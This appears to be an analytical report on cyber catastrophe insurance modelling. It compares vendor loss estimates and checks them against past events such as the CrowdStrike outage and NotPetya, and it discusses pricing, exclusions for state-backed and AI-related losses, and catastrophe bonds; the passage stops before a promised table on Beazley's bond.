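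The models disagree very widely about single companies. In the 2024 study, the coefficient of variation between models ranged from about 0.8 to 1.05, depending on the country. A company whose average annual loss was $100 in one model, $300 in another and $1,100 in a third would have a coefficient of roughly 1. For the whole market's 1-in-200-year loss in the 2025 comparison, the coefficient is 0.4 to 0.5. A model may therefore be a poor guide to which of two clients is riskier, even when the models' market totals are within a factor of about two of each other.

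The studies looked for company characteristics that predict how much the models disagree, and revenue was the leading one. This method can identify the companies on which the models differ most, but it is poorly suited to explaining why one vendor's total is twice another's. If one vendor doubled the frequency of every event in its catalogue, the coefficient would change by a similar amount for most companies, and no characteristic would appear responsible. The 2025 report's explanation, based on footprint and frequency, is more useful for understanding differences in totals.

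The evidence on whether the models are converging is mixed. *Under the Lens* described them as gradually converging, but nine months later *Refocusing the Lens* found that modelled losses were "not necessarily converging". Between the 2023 and 2025 market estimates, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 4.4 to 3.7 at the 50-year return period but rose from 2.1 to 2.3 at the 200-year return period.

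### Revenue and location as stand-ins for technology

Coalition objects to the way Guy Carpenter built its synthetic portfolio. It argues that location, industry and revenue describe exposure to many hazards well, but that cyber losses accumulate because firms share technology and suppliers. A portfolio that matches the market's revenues and countries may not match its technology, which could distort or even inflate the simulated losses.

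The argument is strongest for individual insurers. Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 clients with the same revenues in the same countries, but 400 of the first insurer's clients use a certain cloud provider and only 100 of the second's do. A model that applies the provider's 25% market share to both portfolios would estimate 250 users in each. Its loss estimate would be far too low for the first insurer and 2.5 times the correct figure for the second.

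For the market as a whole, 25% may be about right, because such errors cancel out across insurers. The objection therefore applies less to Guy Carpenter's totals. Those totals could still be wrong if insured companies use different technology from uninsured ones, which is possible because large companies are much more likely to have cover.

The 2024 divergence study could not settle this question. None of its technology variables ranked among the main causes of disagreement, but fewer than 10% of its companies had any technology data, and Guy Carpenter warned that the sample was limited. Gallagher's sensitivity tests give better evidence that client details affect model results. Gallagher ran an example portfolio through five models. In one test it removed the company names, without which a model cannot look up which technology a company uses, and in another it removed the industry codes.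 Coalition reports that some models' results moved by between −55% and +35% when such information was missing.

Coalition has a commercial interest in this argument. In the same article, it promotes its own model, citing the model's use of data that Coalition continuously collects about its policyholders' systems. These data should describe Coalition's own clients more accurately, but they do not show how often a catastrophe occurs, which Coalition has never observed either. Coalition also had to scale up from a limited portfolio to estimate losses across the market.

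### What agreement would prove

The disagreement between models puts a lower limit on how wrong at least one of them must be. One model puts the 1-in-200-year loss at $20.1 billion and another puts it at $45.6 billion, so whatever the true loss is, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. For the 1-in-50-year loss, that minimum factor is 1.9. If all three models gave the same figure, we couldn't calculate a minimum error this way, but the figure could still be wrong.

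The value of agreement between vendors depends on how they reached it. Their views of ransomware have moved closer together, which Guy Carpenter attributes partly to evidence that attacks had become more frequent. That evidence gives some reason to trust the models on ordinary ransomware, but little reason to trust them on a malware event that hits thousands of firms at once. CyberCube had also started to treat ransom payments as a separate type of cover, as the other models did, which made the outputs easier to compare but added no knowledge of the risk.

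All three vendors also built their baselines on American companies, for which the data are best, and then extended them to other countries, each using its own method. A flaw in the American data could therefore bias all three models in the same direction.

Customers can also push the models closer together. *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role in Closing the Cyber Insurance Protection Gap* (Johansmeyer, 2024) reports interviews with five people who worked or had worked for modelling companies. One, a former employee, complained of "no common ground where they are consistent" and thought the market believed all the models' estimates were too high. All five said they lacked past events to refer to and needed more data from insurers. Johansmeyer warns that vendors face pressure to match what clients already believe about extreme losses, even when those beliefs have no scientific basis. Guidewire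 cut Cyence's loss estimates for small and medium-sized firms partly in response to "market feedback". That feedback may have contained real information about claims, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a preference for lower numbers.

Insurers' own opinions are not independent evidence either. InsurTech Insights reports that 75% of the 40 largest American and European cyber insurers use CyberCube's platform. Many of them could therefore reach similar estimates simply because they use the same software.

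The models can also share the same gaps. Guy Carpenter noted in 2025 that vendors' models did not yet properly cover accidental failures such as the CrowdStrike outage. The Cyber Industry Steering Group, whose members include Moody's, says another gap is events that hit only a few companies but cost each of them a great deal. Its examples include the 2024 thefts of data from customers of Snowflake, a data storage provider, and the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods. A catalogue would need an enormous number of events to include every possible combination of industry, country and software. Omitting these events mostly affects losses with short return periods for a large, varied insurer, but it could also affect the 1-in-200-year loss for an insurer that specialises in a single industry.

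Averaging the models is a common response to disagreement. Gallagher recalls that many property insurers did this after 2011, when one vendor's updates to its hurricane and windstorm models sharply raised estimated losses on unchanged portfolios. If three models have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the reduction is only 11%. Averaging does not reduce any bias that all three models share.

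Agreement between vendors' models would be stronger evidence if each vendor estimated the frequency and footprint of the same set of events before seeing the others' estimates. Users could then tell whether two similar totals came from similar assumptions or from errors that happened to cancel. Johansmeyer found that openness about methods had helped one specialised vendor win clients' trust, but that vendors fear giving away the methods they sell.

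## How past estimates compared with what happened

Past events can show how well modellers estimated the cost of a known event, whether they foresaw that kind of event, and whether they gave it the right probability. Success at one does not imply success at the others. Someone who knows which software failed, and for how long, can estimate the cost without having expected the failure. Modellers can also include the right event in a model but overestimate its frequency by a factor of ten.

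Few cost estimates can be checked, because few events have a settled total cost. Modellers foresaw the broad kinds of event that occurred, but often not the specific form they took. There is almost no record against which to check estimates of the probability of rare events.

### Estimates of the CrowdStrike loss

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. According to Actuarial Review, the update supplied 21 input fields to software designed for 20, which crashed Windows machines. About 8.5 million devices failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after roughly 90 minutes, and 90% of the affected systems were working again 19 hours later, according to CyberCube's *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage*.

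Estimates of the insured loss followed within two weeks. CyberCube and Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) gave global figures. Carrier Management reported estimates from Coalition and from the modelling and insurance firm Parametrix, and a minimum from Property Claim Services (PCS), which compiles industry loss totals. *CrowdStrike Disruption* (Cappelletti, 2024) quotes a much higher preliminary figure from the rating agency Fitch.

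| Estimator | Insured loss | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide, including CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Business interruption under cyber policies worldwide |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 firms except Microsoft |
| Coalition | $270 million to $960 million | Cyber policyholders in the United States |
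| PCS | At least $250 million | Standalone cyber policies and cyber cover within broader policies |
| Fitch | "Mid-to-high single digit" billions | Insured losses worldwide |

These figures agree less well than they seem to. Parametrix's minimum for fewer than 500 companies is $540 million, while Guy Carpenter's minimum for the whole world is $300 million. The global loss includes those companies' losses, so if Parametrix was right, the lower third of Guy Carpenter's range was too low. Coalition's estimate covers only American policyholders, as Day (2024) explains in *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under*. PCS's figure is the threshold at which it classes an event as a cyber catastrophe, not an estimate of the total loss.

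Guy Carpenter started with events in the vendors' catalogues that resembled the outage and lasted about as long. It adjusted their footprints to match Falcon's market share and the affected versions of Windows. It kept only business interruption cover, because an accident involves no ransom or stolen data, and ran the adjusted events at several levels of intensity. It estimated that the outage hit fewer than 1% of insured companies.

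Estimating losses after an event is much easier than forecasting them. Guy Carpenter knew the cause, the product and roughly how long the outage lasted, but the top of its range was still more than three times the bottom. One reason is that many outages lasted about as long as the waiting periods in cyber policies, which it puts at 4 to 12 hours. If a client was down for 12 hours, a policy with a four-hour waiting period pays for eight hours of lost income, one with an eight-hour period pays for four, and one with a 12-hour period pays nothing. An error of a few hours in the outage length or the waiting period can double the estimated payout for that client or reduce it to zero.

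Artemis explains that PCS collects figures from insurers after such events, but no settled total for CrowdStrike appears to be public. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* comes closest to providing one, reporting that people in the industry called the financial impact negligible.

Beazley's experience also suggests a fairly small loss. It said in August 2024 that the outage had not changed its outlook for the year. Artemis' *Beazley hails cat bonds, says cyber underwriting proved resilient to CrowdStrike* (2024) inferred that its losses were far below $500 million, the level at which part of its reinsurance was thought to start paying. Beazley's chief executive, Adrian Cox, said it had received only a small fraction as many notifications from clients as after some lesser-known failures of shared providers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides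 CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024). Yet Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions* reported that Cox expected the whole industry to lose billions. Beazley may have been luckier than its competitors, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

"Negligible" does not specify an amount, but it does limit the plausible range. Many insurers would call a $300 million loss negligible, since it is 2% of Guy Carpenter's estimate of $15.8 billion in annual premiums, but none would say that of a $5 billion loss, which is 32%. Coalition's upper figure of $960 million also seems too large to call negligible, because it would have been more than a fifth of what American insurers spent on all cyber claims in 2024. The later evidence therefore counts heavily against Fitch's figure and somewhat against the upper ends of the other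 estimates, but it cannot show which of the remaining estimates was best.

### The economic loss from CrowdStrike

Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, again excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in lost revenue and extra expenses. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion of this, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $860 million. Parametrix calculated its estimate of insured losses by assuming that policies would cover 10–20% of the total. Cyence's estimate of economic losses was lower even though it covered all companies, at $1–3 billion with a best estimate of $1.7 billion.

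Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the Cyence figure for two reasons. First, $5.4 billion would make the outage more costly than WannaCry, which seems implausible to him. But his WannaCry figure also comes from Cyence, so he is using one of the company's estimates to support another. Second, insurers told him the economic loss was not far above the insured loss. But insurers mostly see clients who claim. A client whose systems came back within the waiting period may never have reported its loss, and uninsured firms had no insurer to report to.

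Delta Air Lines, the hardest-hit airline, says it lost $500 million, which is 29% of Cyence's best estimate of $1.7 billion for all companies worldwide. Delta has a reason to give a high figure, because it has told CrowdStrike that it intends to sue, but its claim still makes Cyence's estimate look low. The true economic loss could plausibly be anywhere from $2 billion to well above $5 billion.

There is also no agreed way to rank such events. Henderson and colleagues rank them by number of insurance claimants. They put the 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit first among the events of 2020–2024, and CrowdStrike third. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates incidents from one to five by their effect on the country, gave CrowdStrike a three and rated it well above MOVEit, according to Computer Weekly.

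### Large losses with few claims

In February 2024 an attack shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that handles payments for American medical providers. A model of supplier failures would predict a wave of claims from providers unable to collect their income. The wave was smaller than it could have been, probably because UnitedHealth gave providers short-term funding, as CyberCube explains in its lessons from CrowdStrike. PCS still expected insured losses above $250 million, according to Artemis's *PCS designates Change Healthcare & MOVEit as cyber catastrophe loss events* (2024).

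The rescue funding makes the Change Healthcare event hard to use as a test of loss models. If a model had predicted three times as many claims as occurred, it might have overestimated how much providers depend on Change Healthcare, or it might have estimated that correctly and failed only to anticipate the funding. CyberCube calls the event a missed opportunity to learn, because interruptions at suppliers make up a large part of modelled catastrophe losses and insurers have seen few such claims.

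Even the economic total is doubtful. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) puts it at $1.6 billion, but the article it cites is about the $1.35–1.6 billion cost that UnitedHealth itself expected in 2024. The figure therefore seems to leave out providers' losses.

Two cloud outages in October 2025 raised the problem of waiting periods again. On 20 October, two automated systems at Amazon Web Services tried to update the same data at the same time, causing a disruption that lasted up to 12 hours. CyberCube estimated that it affected more than 70,000 organisations and cost insurers between $38 million and $581 million, according to Actuarial Review. Cover for interruption at a supplier often starts only after eight hours or more, so whether clients were down for slightly less or slightly more than that could explain much of the 15-fold range.

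Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure Front Door, a service that delivers websites and applications. A software bug had disabled the controls that should have caught the mistake. Amazon and Microsoft together have about half of the cloud market, so these outages confirm that the largest providers can fail. They provide little evidence about an outage of several days, for which the estimates from catastrophe models differ most.

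We can learn even less from insurers' claims about the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, because the loss was largely uninsured. A modeller who predicted almost no insured loss from such an attack would have been right, however large the total loss. Chubb writes that a carmaker's shutdown, apparently this one, sent "shock waves throughout the entire British economy" and led to numerous class-action lawsuits.

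Lists of past cyber catastrophes also leave out the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts an event only if it cost more than $800 million and had a significant number of victims. Johansmeyer treats the attack as a large single loss, like the 2017 data theft from the credit bureau Equifax, and argues that such losses don't necessarily have the same wide secondary effects as a catastrophe. The distinction suits an insurer whose clients include one carmaker, but it is much less useful to the carmaker's suppliers, many of which lost sales at the same time and from the same cause.

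### What NotPetya, WannaCry and SoBig cost

NotPetya has the best loss reconstruction of any large cyberattack, published by Crosignani and co-authors in 2023. As Halstead and Righetti describe it, the team first added up the losses reported by eight directly infected companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. The team then compared the results of those companies' suppliers and customers with those of similar firms that had no such link. The customers' revenue was $7.3 billion lower than the comparison implied. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

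The figure could be too high because a customer's lost sale may have gone to a rival or been made a month later. It could also be too low because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including them would bring the total to roughly $17 billion. They get only $2.6 billion when they start from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim about the national cost and adjust for income in other countries. They trust the minister's claim less and settle on about $10 billion.

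In this study, customers lost four times as much as the infected companies. The Bashe scenario adds only about 45% for knock-on losses, and the model by Beazley, Munich Re and Gallagher Re adds far less. The comparison is imperfect because an unusual number of companies depend on the shipping line Maersk, one of the eight infected, and because lost revenue overstates economic loss. Still, this study is the only careful measurement of knock-on losses from a worm, and it suggests that the scenarios may underestimate them.

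The White House also put NotPetya's cost at $10 billion, which has become the standard figure. Johansmeyer's history of cyber losses includes NotPetya among the events with a narrow range of estimates, $8 billion to $10 billion, after he excludes two outliers of $3 billion and $57 billion. But the $8 billion seems to come from his own off-the-cuff remark at a conference. The estimate by Crosignani and co-authors, which agrees with the White House figure, is much better support because they worked from company accounts.

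Halstead and Righetti made two rough estimates of WannaCry's cost. If each of its 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. This estimate depends on the number of computers NotPetya infected, which comes from one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company. The other estimate scales up the costs to England's National Health Service and gives about $1 billion. Published figures for those costs range from £5.9 million, for hospitals and specialist care alone, to £92 million. A range of $1–4 billion is reasonable, but the true figure could plausibly be outside it.

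The evidence for older worms is far worse. Estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm presented at a single congressional hearing in November 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Other published estimates are even higher.

| Event | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $500 million | $37.1 billion | 74 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $2.6 billion | $57 billion | 22 |
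| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion | $15.8 billion | 16 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $1 billion | $8 billion | 8 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1 billion | $5.4 billion | 5 |

A simple check can sometimes rule out the high figure. Some estimates of losses from MOVEit multiplied the number of stolen records by a standard cost per record. Johansmeyer points out that this method implies a loss of about $200 million for the reinsurer Wilton Re, nearly 80% of a year's premiums, but the company announced no such loss. He therefore uses $1 billion for MOVEit, which he got from private conversations with insurance executives.

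No such check is available for SoBig. Johansmeyer chose $37 billion because mi2g, a consultancy he considers credible, had given a similar figure. Halstead and Righetti note that consultancies of that period did not share their methods and may have had reasons to exaggerate. In 2025 dollars, SoBig accounts for $73 billion of the roughly $357 billion that Johansmeyer attributes to 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998. Using the lowest figure from the hearing instead would cut that total by about a fifth.

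Johansmeyer acknowledges these problems, and they don't undermine his main conclusion that cyber catastrophes have cost much less than natural disasters. If the early figures are exaggerated, the gap is even larger than they suggest. But the same figures are a poor basis for estimating how often a $10 billion event happens.

### Which kinds of event modellers foresaw

Most cyber modellers distinguish three kinds of catastrophe: widespread cloud outages, malware attacks and data thefts. They mostly treat these as separate processes. In its lessons from the CrowdStrike outage, CyberCube admitted that this thinking was "misguided". Computers in a cloud provider's data centre and computers in a client's office often run the same version of Windows, so one faulty CrowdStrike update stopped both.

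The separation affects the size of the largest losses. Suppose a cloud outage and a failure of office computers each have a 2% annual chance and each cost an insurer $100 million. If they are independent, both happen in the same year once in 2,500 years. If half of the failures of each type come from a single fault that causes both, a year with $200 million of losses happens about once in 100 years.

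According to Guy Carpenter, some vendors' catalogues contained only malicious events, while others included accidents but none directly comparable to the outage. The outage hit firms that installed security updates automatically, which insurers normally regard as a sign that a client is safer to insure. CyberCube suggests that insurers might charge such firms less to cover ordinary losses and more to cover catastrophes.

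Modellers foresaw the CrowdStrike outage only in general terms. They had long warned that the failure of one widely used product could stop thousands of firms from operating but, judging by the published catalogues, had not modelled a security company accidentally disabling its customers' machines. The general warning is enough to justify limits on exposure to any one product. Estimating the loss requires more detail, because an accident with a quick fix costs insurers far less than an attack that disables the same machines.

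The 2019 scenarios were also much larger than the events that followed. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated that year that a theft of data from a large email provider might cost American insurers $19 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). Guy Carpenter later counted five events between May 2023 and July 2024 that it calls "Kitty Cats", meaning shared losses of moderate size: MOVEit, Change Healthcare, CrowdStrike, the Snowflake data thefts and an attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers.

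Guy Carpenter estimated that the five events together could cost more than 10% of annual premiums if they fell within one reinsurance contract. It also found them harder to model than the largest catastrophes, since no ready-made scenarios exist for them. A series of smaller events occurred, rather than the single enormous one insurers had concentrated on. The large scenarios could still happen, but a catalogue of scenarios can be right about the worst case and still be a poor guide to the next five years.

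*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that insurers had successfully priced in NotPetya, WannaCry and CrowdStrike because premiums did not rise much afterwards. This may be true of CrowdStrike, but it is hard to accept for NotPetya. Insurers lost more than $3 billion, mostly under policies that were not written for cyber risk, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. Cyber premiums could stay flat because other policies paid. An insurer that covers a factory against physical damage, and pays when malware wipes its computers, has not priced in that risk.

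### The ransomware wave of 2019

Insurers can also have a bad year without a single large event. In 2019 criminals began to spread ransomware much faster, partly because its developers rented it to others, and claims rose throughout the year. CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) says that insurers only recognised the full effect in early 2020, when they saw the 2019 accounts. According to its analysis of NAIC data, US loss ratios had risen by 30 percentage points on average, and insurers were losing money.

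If claims had previously taken 45% of premiums, a 30-point rise would have brought them to 75%, an increase of two-thirds relative to premiums. Insurers could not pass the higher costs on at once, because a client that renewed for a year in December 2019 kept its old price until December 2020. Prices then rose quickly, but CyberCube says insurers took longer to change the security standards they required from clients.

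Henderson and colleagues date the ransomware trend from 2020 rather than 2019 and describe the bad years as a set of unusually large losses at single companies. That description is accurate for each claim, but it can hide the fact that the criminals behind the claims had all adopted a better business model within a year or two. The victims did not share a supplier or a software flaw. A model that treats ordinary losses as independent events with a constant frequency cannot represent such a change, and neither can a catalogue of named catastrophes.

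CyberCube now estimates a 25% chance that an insurer's loss ratio will exceed its plan by 10 points in any given year, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a chance in the "low single digits" of 30 points. These figures cover changes in the frequency and severity of losses but not prices, so falling prices could make a bad result more likely. If "low single digits" means 3%, about one decade in four would contain a year like 2019. The market's recent history contains one such year, which is consistent with an annual chance of 3% but also with 10%. That history is not an independent test of the figures, because CyberCube set them after the wave and could take it into account.

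### Testing a return period

Short return periods are the easiest to test. CyberCube estimated that losses as large as those from the CrowdStrike outage have a return period of two to six years, depending on whether the outage cost $400 million or $1.5 billion. It also said the outage could be the largest insured loss in the 20-year history of policies written specifically for cyber risk.

These two statements are hard to reconcile if the loss was near the bottom of the range. The early years are weak evidence, because the market was so small that the same outage would have cost insurers far less. But if a $400 million loss comes once every two years on average, the chance of having none in the previous five years is only 3%. If the loss was $1.5 billion and comes once every six years, the chance is 40%. Later evidence on claims points to a smaller loss, which would suggest that CyberCube's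 model overestimates how often such losses happen. Alternatively, MOVEit or Change Healthcare may have cost insurers as much as CrowdStrike did. Published totals for all three events would largely settle which explanation is right.

CyberCube estimated insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage at 3–10% of annual premiums, and a 1-in-200-year loss at 234%. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, so even if the first proved accurate, it would be weak evidence that the model is accurate for the worst years.

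Most of the evidence for testing estimates of rare losses comes from years without one. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares annual chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. The last column gives the odds in favour of the lower rate for someone who at first thought both equally likely.

| Quiet years | Chance if the rate is 1 in 50 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 200 | Odds in favour of 1 in 200 |
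|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 4.6 to 1 |
| 197 | 2% | 37% | 20 to 1 |

Each quiet year multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. Cyber insurance is less than 30 years old, so its history is too short to distinguish these two rates, even if the technology and the attackers had stayed the same. A catastrophe would be more informative than a quiet year but not decisive, because exactly one in 20 years would favour the higher rate by 3 to 1.

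Modellers could learn faster by testing many kinds of event together. Twenty years without any of ten independent kinds of catastrophe would count as 200 quiet years, which would favour an annual rate of 1 in 200 for each kind over 1 in 50 by about 21 to 1. This works only if the kinds are independent, and the CrowdStrike outage is a reason to doubt that. The combined test also checks only whether the rates are too high overall, so one badly wrong rate could go unnoticed.

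Another approach is to estimate the frequency of large events from that of smaller ones. Henderson and colleagues extended their Pareto fit for the number of victims per event beyond the sizes seen in 2020–2024. They expect an event as large as MOVEit about every 4 years, one ten times larger about every 28 years, and one 100 times larger about every 206 years. If MOVEit cost $2 billion and losses rise in proportion to the number of victims, the event 100 times larger would cost $200 billion.

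The middle figure, a return period of 28 years, implies about one event costing at least $10 billion since 1998. By Johansmeyer's estimates in 2025 dollars, there have been ten. Seven of those happened before 2005, but damage estimates for that period are the least reliable, and computers were easier to infect then. Only one, NotPetya, has happened since 2009, which fits the prediction well. Henderson and colleagues also emphasise the recent period and find their result plausible. Whether the estimate matches the record therefore depends on the starting year, and conditions like those of the early 2000s could return.

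The estimate that a $200 billion loss would occur once in 206 years is very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues repeated the fit on 10,000 random resamples of their data and averaged the resulting return periods, which had a standard deviation of 621 years, three times the average. A few very long return periods can raise such an average and make the loss look rarer than the fits as a whole imply. For example, if two equally plausible fits give return periods of 20 and 400 years, the average is 210 years. But the annual probabilities are 5% and 0.25%, which average 2.6%, or once in 38 years. An insurer deciding how much capital to hold needs the average probability, and by that measure a $200 billion loss could be several times more likely than once in 206 years.

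## What prices, policy terms and catastrophe bonds reveal

Insurers lose money when they charge too little, so their prices might contain information about risk that loss records lack. But prices also depend on competition, on how much capital is available to back policies, and on what those policies exclude. Any of these can push prices down while the risk goes up, so falling cyber premiums don't necessarily mean that insurers expect AI to have little effect on losses.

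### Prices since 2020

Cyber insurance was highly profitable for most of its history. After ransomware claims rose, prices went up sharply in 2020 and 2021. Pain writes that insurers also tightened their terms and offered less cover, partly because they feared that a single event could hit many clients. The price increase therefore reflected both past losses and correlated losses that insurers feared but had not experienced.

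Cyber insurance prices have fallen since the third quarter of 2023, according to an index from the broker Marsh that Dyson cites. The fall began soon after claims recorded by the broker Aon rose by nearly 50% in the first quarter of that year. In the first quarter of 2026, American prices were almost flat. British prices fell by 7% on average, and by 19% for companies with revenue of £1–5 billion. Insurers were also adding cover, so the price of the same protection probably fell further.

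Moody's, meanwhile, warned that attackers can now scan networks at machine speed, often faster than defenders can install patches, and that an attack which once took weeks can take hours (reported in Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

An insurer can lower its price without lowering its estimate of risk. Suppose a client pays a premium of $100: $50 for ordinary claims, $5 for shared events, $30 for running costs and $15 for capital and profit. The price then drops to $93. The insurer may expect 14% less in ordinary claims because its clients have better security. It may expect the same claims but accept $8 for capital and profit. Or it may think a catastrophe is twice as likely, raise the amount for shared events to $10, and accept only $3 for capital and profit.

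The 2025 fall in American claims per policy is some evidence that security improved. But insurers told Dyson that both the number and the cost of claims were rising. The largest British price cuts went to big companies, while Chubb's American claim costs rose most for big companies. Comparing the two countries is rough, but it counts against better security as the main reason for the price cuts.

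The evidence for competition and surplus capital is stronger. A Marsh executive told Dyson that insurers were competing hardest for first-time buyers. According to Gallagher Re, reinsurers had "more-than-adequate capacity" for cyber risk in January 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* that by October investors were accepting the lowest reward since 2017 for catastrophe risk of all kinds, including hurricane risk, where better computer security cannot explain the fall in price.

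Insurers may also have underestimated the risk, and prices cannot rule this out because they would reflect the same mistake. The insurers Dyson interviewed consider their prices adequate, partly because claims are still manageable, but that is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. In 2019, insurers needed about a year to see the full effect of a change that was already under way.

### What the price leaves out

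A premium covers only the losses that the policy pays, so changing the terms can lower the price without changing the risk. The insurer from the earlier example has a 2% annual chance of a $50 million cloud outage, a 1% chance of a $100 million data theft and a 0.5% chance of a $300 million malware attack. It loses $3.5 million a year on average.

Suppose the insurer lowers its limit for outages at suppliers, which halves the cost of the cloud event, and excludes attacks by states, which make up half the malware risk. Its average annual loss drops 36% to $2.25 million, and its 1-in-200-year loss drops from $300 million to $100 million. The attacks are as likely and as damaging as before, but clients now bear more of the cost. Exclusions for failures of power and telecommunications networks also shift costs to clients.

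An exclusion protects an insurer only if courts agree that it applies. The drug company Merck lost about $1.4 billion when NotPetya damaged more than 40,000 of its computers in 2017. It claimed under "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of loss that they do not exclude. The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by governments, and the American government had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required a link to military action and that a cyberattack spread through civilian accounting software had no such link. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court heard the case.

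Merck's premiums therefore reveal little about how likely its insurers thought a state cyberattack was, since they believed that they had excluded it.

Lloyd's responded to this uncertainty with new rules for cyber policies that start or renew from 31 March 2023. Insurers in its market must exclude losses from war, and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Policies can still cover the theft of one company's data by a foreign intelligence service. Each policy must also set out how the insurer and client will decide whether a state was responsible. Attribution can be slow. The United States and Britain took more than seven months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya. In 2022 Swiss Re called attribution a core problem for the market.

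These exclusions depend on who carries out the attack, so they protect insurers less if AI gives criminals abilities that only states used to have. In the example, the insurer still covers a 0.25% annual chance of criminal malware. If AI doubles that chance to 0.5%, the 1-in-200-year loss returns to $300 million, even if courts enforce the exclusion in full.

### AI exclusions and silent policies

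*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND, an American research organisation, examines how insurers treat losses that involve AI. Romanosky and Robinson read the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators, along with incident databases and court records. They sorted insurers into three groups, which Hinton (2026) describes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

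Some insurers exclude AI losses. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies by using optional clauses from ISO, which writes standard policy wording. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted these clauses. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a lawyer says that more and more insurers are filing to use them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some specialty policies. It applies to the use and development of AI and to a company's public statements about AI.

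Other insurers cover AI explicitly. Munich Re insures firms against errors and bias in their AI models. In 2024, Coalition added a clause covering AI-related security failures and payments that criminals obtain with deepfakes.

The largest group's policies do not mention AI. RAND identified this group by elimination, so the filings don't show whether these insurers accepted the risk knowingly or never considered it. RAND concludes that such policies may still cover AI-related losses, but that disputes are more likely. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly finds that insurers have largely not priced the risk from AI agents into existing insurance.

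Most of this debate is about clients' own AI systems. If criminals use AI to break into a hospital and encrypt its files, the hospital has an ordinary ransomware claim under its cyber policy, and an ISO clause in its liability policy does not change that. RAND treats AI that strengthens existing attacks as one way for losses to accumulate, and the failure of an AI model that many firms share as another. AI exclusions are therefore poor evidence of what insurers believe about AI-enabled attacks. A clause as broad as Berkley's could still cause a dispute over such an attack if an insurer added it to a cyber policy.

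### How a cyber catastrophe bond works

A catastrophe bond transfers part of an insurer's risk to investors. The investors pay money into a separate company, which holds it as collateral. Each year they receive the return on the collateral plus a risk spread, which the insurer pays. If a loss meets the bond's conditions, the insurer takes some or all of the collateral. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends.

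Catastrophe bonds seem more informative than premiums, because arrangers publish a modelled loss alongside the price. Suppose an insurer sells a $100 million bond whose investors start to lose money when a single cyber event costs the insurer $500 million, and lose everything at $600 million. A model estimates a 2% annual chance of an event that costs at least $600 million, and a 1% chance of one that costs between $500 million and $600 million, in which case investors lose half their money on average. The expected annual loss is 2% + (1% × 0.5), or 2.5% of the bond.

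If the spread is 10%, investors receive $10 million a year and expect to lose $2.5 million. The spread divided by the expected loss is called the multiple, and here it is 4. The other $7.5 million compensates investors for the risk of losing their whole investment and for the chance that the model is wrong.

To get the investors' own estimate of the expected loss from the spread, one has to assume what multiple they require:

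| Multiple that investors require | Expected loss implied by a 10% spread |
|---|---|
| 1 (no reward for risk) | 10% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 1.25% |

The same price is consistent with an expected loss of 10% or of 1.25%, and nothing in the price itself shows which is right.

### Beazley's $300 million bond

In December 2025, Beazley completed the largest cyber catastrophe bond so far. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* gives its terms. The bond runs for three years, to the end of 2028. It has an indemnity trigger, so it pays according to Beazley's own losses rather than an index of the whole market's, and the trigger applies to each event separately. RMS, now part of Moody's, modelled the risk. The last column of the table divides the spread by the expected loss.

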